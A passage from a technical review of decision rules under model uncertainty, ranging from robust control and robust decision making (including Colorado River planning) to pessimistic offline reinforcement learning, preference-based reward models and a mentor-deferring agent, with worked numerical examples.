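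The method adds something when the imagined sample comes from the action under consideration. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* takes this approach and bases the size of the set on the error rates of a test at a future date. Suppose the shop imagines five days of sales at a price of 12.5. With a limit of 10%, it must allow for average sales as low as 45.6 instead of 50, regardless of the reason for the shortfall or the shape of the demand curve.

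This does not cover the rival. The set excludes average sales of 20 because a single day's sales would reveal them with an error probability below 0.01%. The approach guards against errors that could go unnoticed for a long time. That is reasonable for a price, which the shop can change after one bad day, but a company that has built a factory gains little from quickly discovering that it was wrong.

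The choice of imagined sample matters far more than the choice of percentage. At the five old prices, the demand curve with the rival predicts the same sales as the nominal line, so the detection-error probability is 50%. If a shop used those prices for the test and allowed any curve, it would have to guard against zero sales at a price of 12.5.

### Fear that every model is wrong

Hansen and Sargent later combined the two kinds of doubt. In their *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (2019), an investor does not know which of several models is best and also doubts all of them. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) gives a decision theory for this case. It distinguishes structured models, which someone has proposed for a scientific or practical reason, from unstructured ones, which have no rationale of their own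 and are used only to test what happens if the structured models are wrong.

If 𝒬 is the set of structured models and u(v) the utility of action v, the most tractable version of their rule ranks actions by

$$V(v)=\min_P\Big\{\mathbb E_P[u(v)]+\lambda\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\Big\}=\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_Q\big[e^{-u(v)/\lambda}\big]\Big\}$$

The first form is a variational rule that penalizes each distribution P according to its relative entropy from the nearest structured model. The second form uses only the structured models, so it doesn't require a search through all possible distributions. A smaller λ means a lower penalty and more fear of misspecification.

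As λ grows without limit, the rule becomes max-min over the structured models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, within their family of rules, max-min is the only one that always preserves a ranking of two actions that holds under every structured model. They call this attitude misspecification neutral. Someone who uses max-min is therefore cautious about which structured model is right but acts as if one of them is.

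For the shop, take the lines within a tolerance of 90 as the structured models and one day's revenue as utility. With normally distributed sales, the second form reduces to

$$V(p)=\text{guaranteed revenue at }p\;-\;\frac{15\,p^2}{2\lambda}$$

The extra term grows with the price, because each missing sale costs more at a higher price. The best price falls from 9.35 under max-min to about 9.2 with λ = 42 and about 8.75 with λ = 10.

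The guarantee changes more than the price does. At a price of 12.5, the score with λ = 10 is 331, so expected revenue is at least 331 minus ten times the relative entropy of true sales from the nearest line. When the rival cuts sales to 20, that relative entropy is 8.4 and the guarantee falls to 247, just below the true revenue of 250. With λ = 42 the guarantee is about 70, which is valid but of little use. The max-min guarantee of 448 would have been false.

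A detection-error limit of 10% over five days at 12.5 would imply a λ of roughly 42. The shop would need to distrust its models far more than that to get a useful floor against the rival, and it could not learn from its data that it should.

### When some of the records are wrong

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, use "misspecification" differently, to mean that a small share of records are entirely false. They treat this together with chance variation in a finite sample and small measurement errors in every record. More data reduce only the sampling variation. They show that existing methods typically handle one of the three problems well and can fail on the others. Their method combines a relative-entropy set, to handle sampling error, with a second distance that allows small shifts in all the data and large shifts in a few records.

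In the earlier stocking example, considering sampling error and false records together changes the decision. Demand was 40 units on half of the 200 days and 80 on the other half, and the shop should stock 80 only if the probability of high demand could exceed 60%. Sampling error alone raises the upper limit on that probability to 57%, and allowing only for up to 5% of the records being false raises it to 55%, so in either case the shop stocks 40. Allowing for both raises the limit to about 62%, so the shop stocks 80.

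In a portfolio test on real share prices, Bennouna and Van Parys report that their method balanced risk and return significantly better than the benchmark methods. Their guarantee still assumes that most of the records describe the conditions in which the decision will take effect. It would not help with a rival who arrives next month or with prices the shop has never charged.

### Looking for the conditions in which a policy fails

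The methods so far all need some measure of distance from a model or from the data. Robust decision making (RDM) does without one. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as a way to use computers to stress-test strategies over a great many plausible futures instead of making better predictions. Analysts usually work through five steps:

1. With the people affected, they list the uncertain conditions, the available actions, the models that link the two, and the measures of success.
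2. They simulate each candidate strategy in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. They search the results for a short description of the futures in which a strategy fails. A good description captures most of the failures and few of the successes.
4. They show decision-makers how the candidates trade one goal against another.
5. They use the failures to design better strategies, add new futures, and start again.

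Suppose the shop needs revenue of 500. At a price of 12.5, it falls short if a rival takes more than 20% of the shop's predicted sales, and at 9.35 it falls short if a rival takes more than 15%. A rival who charges 11 would undercut only the higher price, but one who charges 9 would undercut both. The owner therefore needs to find out whether anyone nearby could sell for less than 12.5. The owner could also charge 12.5 and plan to cut the price if sales fall below 40 on two consecutive days. RDM analysts call the quantity to watch a signpost and the level that prompts action a trigger.

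The analysis leaves the final choice to the owner and gives no probability that a rival will appear. Mogensen and Thorstad's worry applies again here, because an owner who dismisses the possibility is probably making a rough judgement of how likely it is.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people. Agreements from 1922 and 1944 allot 16.5 million acre-feet a year to seven US states and Mexico, more than the river's average flow over the past century. Planning for the river involves all three kinds of disagreement in RAND's definition of deep uncertainty: models give widely different flows, the Bureau of Reclamation expects a drier river but finds no scientific consensus on the probabilities, and after four years of talks the states have not agreed on how to share the shortages.

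The Bureau first used RDM with RAND in a study published in 2012. They simulated the river system in 23,508 futures, which combined different flows, demands and operating rules. The lower basin was vulnerable when the long-term flow averaged less than 15 maf and the flow during some eight-year drought averaged less than 13 maf. They then tested four packages of measures such as conservation, water reuse and desalination. In each simulated year, a manager checked the levels of the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, and the flow over the previous five years, and began the next project on the list if these fell too low. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package with more emphasis on the environment cost $4.75–5.25 billion a year but protected the lake less well. In many of the driest futures, no package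 was enough.

The flow averaged 11.8 maf from 2012 to 2021, the driest ten years on record. The study had identified the danger, but the response in the basin was inadequate. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) concludes that the 2007 operating rules were not robust enough, and that probabilistic projections in earlier planning contributed to poor protection against the drought by understating the risk.

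For the new rules, the Bureau tested its options in 400 futures. Of these, 36 rearrange the flows of 1988 to 2023, 64 come from climate models, and 100 extend the recent drying trend with larger swings between years. Another 50 resample a severe drought of the late sixteenth century, reconstructed from natural records, and 150 combine climate-model flows with ancient sequences of wet and dry years. To choose the last two groups, the analysts described each candidate by 13 statistics, such as its driest five-year average, and repeatedly added the candidate that differed most from those already chosen. Across the 400 futures, average flows from 2027 to 2060 range from about 8 to 20 maf.

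This selection fills gaps well, but it means that a plan that fails in 100 of the 400 futures does not have a 25% chance of failing. The analysts also removed 996 very wet candidates before choosing the last group, and a different cut-off would have changed every success rate. The Bureau partly avoids this problem by reporting results separately for four ranges of flow. The highest is 12–13 maf, which is similar to the past ten years, and the lowest is below 10 maf.

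The Bureau of Reclamation's preferred plan sets limits for ten years, with the detailed rules rewritten about every two years. Annual releases from Lake Powell can range from 5 to 12 million acre-feet, and cuts to the lower basin can reach 3 million. If forecasts put Lake Powell below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000, officials must consult on further action. The Bureau warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs. Every plan does badly in those futures, so they would dominate a min-max calculation over all 400, and the result would be little help in managing the rest.

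### What each approach can promise

| Approach | What it can promise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min over a model set | A floor on the expected result, if a model in the set is right | Everything outside the class |
| Minimax regret under partial identification | A limit on the loss compared with the best action, for every possibility the data leave open | Protection against a poor result when all the actions are poor |
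| Hansen and Sargent's detection limit | A floor for every distribution that a chosen test would often miss | Large, obvious changes |
| Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' rule | A floor that falls as the truth moves away from the nearest model | A floor high enough to be useful when the truth is far away |
| Bennouna and Van Parys's set | A limit on expected cost that holds with high probability, if few records are false and other errors are small | A changed world, and actions without data |
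| Robust decision making | A description of the tested futures in which a policy fails | Probabilities, and futures that nobody thought to test |

### Signs that the truth lies outside the set

A nominal model that fits worse than noise can explain is one sign that the truth lies outside the set. If demand is a straight line, then with a noise variance of 15 and three more observations than parameters, the shop's lowest loss should exceed 117 in only 5% of samples. The actual figure, 44, is unremarkable. Another sign would be errors that are all positive at one end of the price range and negative in the middle. But both checks cover only prices the shop has tried, and neither could have revealed the rival at 11.

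A short trial of the proposed action is much more informative. If the shop charged 12.5 for one day and sold 20 units, the lowest loss of any line would rise from 44 to 323. Noise alone would produce a loss that high about once in 4,000 samples. The shop should then change the class of models instead of raising the tolerance, because even the best straight line fits the data poorly.

To check whether conditions have changed, the analyst can build one set from older data and another from recent data. If the two sets have no model in common, the older data probably describe conditions that no longer hold. After setting the price, the shop can also compare its sales with the guarantee. At a price of 9.35, the guaranteed average is about 57 units, so an average below 54 over ten days would be more than two standard errors below the guarantee.

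An analyst can test for partial identification by entering every record twice, keeping the tolerance on the total loss fixed, and recalculating the range of predictions for the proposed action. For the shop with five prices, the range at 12.5 narrows. For the shop that has only ever charged 8, the range at 12.5 stays the same, so the shop will have to try another price.

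## Policies and reward models learned from fixed data

So far the shop has chosen one price. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation that might arise, so choosing a policy settles many successive decisions at once. In offline reinforcement learning, a computer learns a policy from a fixed record of past situations, actions, rewards and the situations that followed, and can't try new actions. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, name health care, digital marketing and robotics as fields that use it because experiments there can be costly or dangerous.

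### Why errors compound

Suppose that each week a policy has a 2% chance of leading the shop into a situation that its records don't cover and that it can't leave. On average, the shop spends 5.6 weeks there over a 25-week plan and 18.8 weeks over a 50-week plan. Doubling the length of the plan therefore more than triples the time spent where the model has no data to support its predictions.

The optimiser makes this worse by favouring policies for which the guesses are too optimistic. A computer that could act would soon correct itself by trying the overrated action and seeing the poor result, but Cristian and colleagues point out that offline learning has no such correction. Early theory avoided the problem by assuming that the data cover everything any policy might do. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) write in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that methods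 built on this assumption routinely fail to converge or amplify their errors when it does not hold.

### A plan for twenty weeks

Suppose the shop takes 600 a week at its usual price, which never drives its regular customers away. At a higher price it takes 800 a week, but the regulars may leave for good, and then it takes only 300 a week at either price. Branches of the same chain have charged the higher price for 20 weeks in total, and the regulars left in one of those weeks.

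In the best-fitting model, the weekly chance of losing them is 5%. With a log-likelihood tolerance of 1.92, the model set includes chances of up to about 20%. The higher price is better under every model for a single week, but over a 20-week plan, whether it is better depends on when the shop charges it.

| Plan, for as long as the regulars stay | Expected revenue at 5% | Expected revenue at 20% |
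|---|---|---|
| Usual price throughout | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Higher price in the last 3 weeks | 12,526 | 12,320 |
| Higher price in the last 10 weeks | 13,013 | 11,232 |
| Higher price throughout | 12,415 | 8,471 |

The nominal policy raises the price after ten weeks. The max-min policy waits until the last three weeks, when the shop would lose little revenue if its regulars left. Waiting lowers the predicted revenue by 3.7% and raises the guarantee by 1,088.

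### Competing with any policy the data cover

Uehara and Sun applied this rule to general models of an environment. A model P gives the probability of each next situation s′ after action a in situation s. They assume that the rewards are known and keep every model whose average log-likelihood is within ζ of the highest:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal M_\zeta}V_P^{\pi},\qquad \mathcal M_\zeta=\Big\{P\in\mathcal M:\ \tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln P(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\ \ge\ \beta_{\max}-\zeta\Big\}$$

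Here V is the total reward that policy π would collect if model P were right, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. β<sub>max</sub> is the highest average log-likelihood in the class. The adversary must use the same model for the entire plan.

If the class contains the true model and ζ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds for every policy π at once:

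$$V^{\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\ln(c'|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The chosen policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The coefficient C<sub>π</sub> measures coverage by comparing how wrong a model can be in the situations π visits with how wrong it is on the record. It never exceeds the largest ratio of how often π takes an action in a situation to how often the record shows that action in that situation. If π spends 10% of its time doing something that makes up 2% of the record, and no other ratio is larger, the ratio is 5 and the shop needs up to five times as much data for the same bound. If π does something the record never shows, the bound may be infinite for π, but it still holds for other policies. This is what Uehara and Sun mean by partial coverage. The factor in front grows with the square of the planning horizon, 1/(1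 − γ), because errors compound.

If the set contains the true model, every policy's guaranteed value is at most its true value. The chosen policy has the highest guaranteed value, so its true value is at least the guaranteed value of π. It therefore falls short of π by at most the difference between π's true and guaranteed values, and this bound does not depend on errors about other policies.

The same argument works for a single price. If true demand is 100 − 4p, a price of 10 earns 600 and, with a tolerance of 90, guarantees 527. The max-min price guarantees at least as much, so it can earn at most 73 less than a price of 10. It actually earns 585, which is 15 less.

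The bound shows which quantities matter, but its value can't be calculated because the constants c and c′ are unspecified. The search over policies and models can also be very hard. Uehara and Sun therefore offered a second method, which repeatedly draws a model from a Bayesian posterior and slightly improves the policy under that model. It needs no explicit pessimism, but its guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

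### Sets of value functions

Xie and colleagues used value functions instead of a model of the environment. A value function estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a situation and then following a given policy. A correct one satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next situation. The training loss is the squared violation of this equation on the recorded data, minus the smallest error that any function in the class achieves when predicting the same targets. Without the subtraction, randomness in the next situation would give even a correct value function a positive loss.

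For each policy, the method keeps the value functions whose loss is within a tolerance and takes the lowest value that any of them gives at the start. It then picks the policy with the highest such value. Many earlier methods instead subtracted a penalty in every situation with little data. Over a long plan, those penalties can add up to a total that no single plausible value function would give. Separate intervals made the shop's earlier decisions too cautious in a similar way. For linear value functions with d coefficients and few possible actions, the method lowers the data requirement by a factor of about d compared with the best earlier bound.

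Applying the Bellman equation to any function in the class of value functions must give another function that is at least approximately in the class. This condition is demanding, and Uehara and Sun note that adding functions to a class can break it. Their own method only needs its class of models to contain the true one. But finding a class that contains a correct model of the whole environment is usually harder than finding one that contains the right value functions.

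The ideal version of Xie and colleagues' rule has to evaluate every policy, which is impractical. In their tractable version, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−1/5</sup> instead of n<sup>−1/2</sup>, so halving it takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. *OPRIDE* (2026), which learns policies from recorded human preferences, builds on the method.

### Doing no worse than the current policy

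A hospital or factory usually has a policy already, and its managers mainly want to know that a new one won't be worse. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the objective to fit this aim. Their method, ARMOR, maximises the worst-case improvement over a reference policy:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{M\in\mathcal M_\alpha}\big\{J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}$$

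J is the expected total reward under model M, which now predicts rewards as well as situations, and α is the tolerance on the training loss. Keeping the reference policy gives zero improvement under every model, so the best worst-case improvement can't be negative. If the set contains the true model, the new policy is at least as good as the reference. This holds however large the tolerance is, even if the record contains no examples of what the reference policy does.

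The ARMOR paper gives the example of an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1.0 at the right end, but the training data shows only moves to the left. Under the ordinary max-min rule, the agent goes left because the reward on the right might be zero. If the reference policy goes right, ARMOR copies it, since going left would earn 0.9 less than the reference policy under a model in which the reward at the right end is 1.0.

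The choice of reference therefore determines much of the result. With a tolerance of 90 and a reference price of 8, the shop would charge about 8.8, and every line in its set predicts at least 5 more revenue than at 8. With a reference of 12.5, it would keep that price, because it is optimal under the nominal line. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove more generally that ARMOR can't improve on a reference policy that is optimal under even one model in the set, so it doesn't protect an owner who starts from an overoptimistic plan.

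Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ARMOR on 14 data sets of simulated robot tasks, using a reference policy that imitated an expert and took actions the data didn't cover. ARMOR was clearly better than the reference on five data sets and never clearly worse, but the confidence intervals overlapped on the other nine, so small losses are possible. The tested program replaces the limit on training loss with fixed penalties. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails if the search for the worst model is too weak.

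### Rewards learned from comparisons

Sometimes the reward itself is uncertain. Developers of language models and robots often ask people which of two results they prefer, then fit a reward model, a function that scores results so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. Under the usual assumption, the probability that a person prefers result B to result A is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(B)-r(A))}}$$

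In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) kept every reward model whose log-likelihood on the recorded comparisons was close to the highest. They scored each policy under each of these models, subtracted the average score of a reference policy under the same model, and chose the policy with the best worst-case result.

The subtraction is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in score. Suppose two reward models fit equally well and score three plans as follows:

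| Reward model | Reference plan | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Second, with 10 added to every score | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Using the first two rows, the max-min rule picks Y, whose lowest score is 1. The third row predicts the same preferences as the second, but if it replaces the second, the rule picks X, whose lowest score is now 3. Subtracting the reference plan's score makes the second and third rows identical, and the rule picks Y whichever one is used.

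The guarantee resembles that of Uehara and Sun in that the policy competes with any target policy that the comparisons cover. If the target is the reference policy, the bound on the shortfall is zero, so using the policy that generated the data as the reference protects against doing worse than that policy. The class of reward functions must contain the true one. The simplest version also requires a known environment. If the environment is unknown, the method needs a second set, for models of the environment.

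Comparisons are a weak source of information in two ways. First, when one result is far better, almost everyone prefers it, so the answers hardly show how much better it is. If scores can differ by up to 5 instead of up to 1, this effect multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by about 875. Second, coverage is harder to achieve. Suppose a target plan has ten steps and the recorded behaviour matches each step half the time, independently. Every step is well covered, but only one record in 1,024 follows the whole plan. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step is not enough when people compare whole sequences, because in some problems the loss stays above a fixed level however many comparisons the analyst collects.

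One remedy is to collect more preference data. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses n expert demonstrations to build a set of policies that very probably contains the expert's own, then narrows the choice with new comparisons. The set's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and a smaller set gives a tighter bound on the losses incurred while comparisons are being collected.

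### Ensembles and the errors they share

Finding the least favourable reward model in a large class is hard. A practical substitute is to train a small ensemble, perhaps five networks with different random starting weights, and give each result the lowest score from any of them. The same shortcut works for models of an environment, and several earlier offline methods used it. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) uses a less pessimistic variant, which draws N models at each step and takes the k-th lowest value. For example, the second-lowest of ten lies on average at about the 18th percentile of the models' predictions.

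The lowest score protects against errors that differ between ensemble members, but not against errors they share. Suppose all the members overrate long answers by 3 points, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five scores for a long answer is then still 1.8 points too high on average, and the lowest of fifty is 0.75 too high. If more training data cut the independent errors to a tenth but left the shared one, the lowest of five would be 2.9 too high on average, and the members' close agreement would make the ensemble look confident.

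Ensemble members can share an error because of how they are trained. Suppose that in every recorded comparison the longer answer was also the more accurate one. A reward model that scores length then fits the data as well as one that scores accuracy, but if length is easier to learn, all five networks may learn to score length. Schweighofer and colleagues found this weakness in retrained networks. The full set of models consistent with the data would still contain the accuracy model, so a thorough search could find it.

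The error can also come from the people who made the comparisons. If they preferred long answers to accurate ones, the accuracy model fits badly and drops out of the set. A better search wouldn't help then, and the developer would need different comparisons, such as short accurate answers against long inaccurate ones, judged by people who have time to check the answers.

### An agent that can ask for help

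*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealised agent that keeps learning as it acts and can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. The agent gives every model in a countable class a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a level β, say 95%, and finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

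To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent then draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and estimates how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's classes contain the true world and the mentor's policy, and that the rewards it receives always exceed some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

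Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ<sub>E</sub> be a model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever, and let w(μ<sub>E</sub>) be its prior probability. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Until E happens, μ<sub>E</sub> fits the data as well as the truth does. If β is high enough, μ<sub>E</sub> probably stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe E in advance or even know that it is dangerous. The theorem requires only that the model class contains μ<sub>E</sub>, which it does if a computer can check for E within the limits that define the class.

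Absurd models in a rich class, which made the rule too cautious in the shop's case, provide the protection here, but relying on them requires extreme caution. If μ<sub>E</sub> has a prior probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999999%. The theorem applies equally to harmless events, so an agent cautious enough to avoid obscure disasters will probably leave it to the mentor to try anything comparably new, including improvements.

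The agent can still improve on the mentor when choosing among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two familiar actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. But Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long any of this takes, and the agent requires far too much computation except with very simple model classes.

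### Whether pessimism is the best rule

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, questioned whether pessimism deserves its place as the standard approach. They considered a choice among k options when the record contains n<sub>i</sub> noisy results for option i. Each rule picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

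where μ̂<sub>i</sub> is the option's average result. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy and a positive α makes it optimistic. Judged by their largest expected regret over all possible problems, all three are optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided α isn't too large in either direction.

This is because any rule can go wrong on the least-tested option. If the shop has tried it only four times and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, its average could easily be off by 0.5. A pessimistic rule may pass it over when it is the best, an optimistic rule may pick it when it is poor, and a greedy rule can make either mistake. Every rule risks a loss of roughly this size. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best possible on every problem.

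Pessimism does better when the data include a good, well-tested option. Suppose one option is worth 1 and has 100 results, while 99 others are worth nothing and have one result each. The highest result among the 99 will be about 2.5, so the greedy rule almost always picks a worthless option. With α = −3.9, a standard value for 100 options, the pessimistic rule gives the good option a score of about 0.6 and the highest-scoring of the others about −1.4. If instead the well-tested option is worth nothing and the other 99 are each worth 1, the pessimistic rule picks the only bad option about half the time, while the optimistic rule picks a good one.

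Xiao and colleagues argue that the first kind of problem is more common. The bound for the pessimistic rule is small if one good option has plenty of data, but the bound for the optimistic rule is small only if every option worse than some good one has plenty of data. If five of ten options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the other five have one result each, the pessimistic rule has the better bound with probability at least 99.6%. In their simulations, the pessimistic rule was the best of the three in a larger share of problems as the number of options rose. Its advantage is probably greater still on real records, since managers tend to repeat what has worked.

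Bhardwaj and colleagues object to judging the pessimistic rule by its worst-case regret, because the rule was designed to maximise the worst-case result, not to minimise worst-case regret. This is a fair defence for someone who needs a guaranteed minimum result, but it doesn't help someone who uses pessimism in the hope of better average results.

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that the greedy rule gives the best average results when the average is taken over both the prior and the data. This greedy rule picks the option with the highest posterior mean rather than the highest raw average, so a high average counts for less when it comes from few results. Suppose the analyst in the first example starts with a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for every option. The estimate for the luckiest worthless option then falls from 2.5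 to about 0.9, while the estimate for the well-tested one stays at 0.98, so the rule usually picks the right option without an explicit penalty. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the lucky option would keep a posterior mean of about 2.1 and the rule would pick it.
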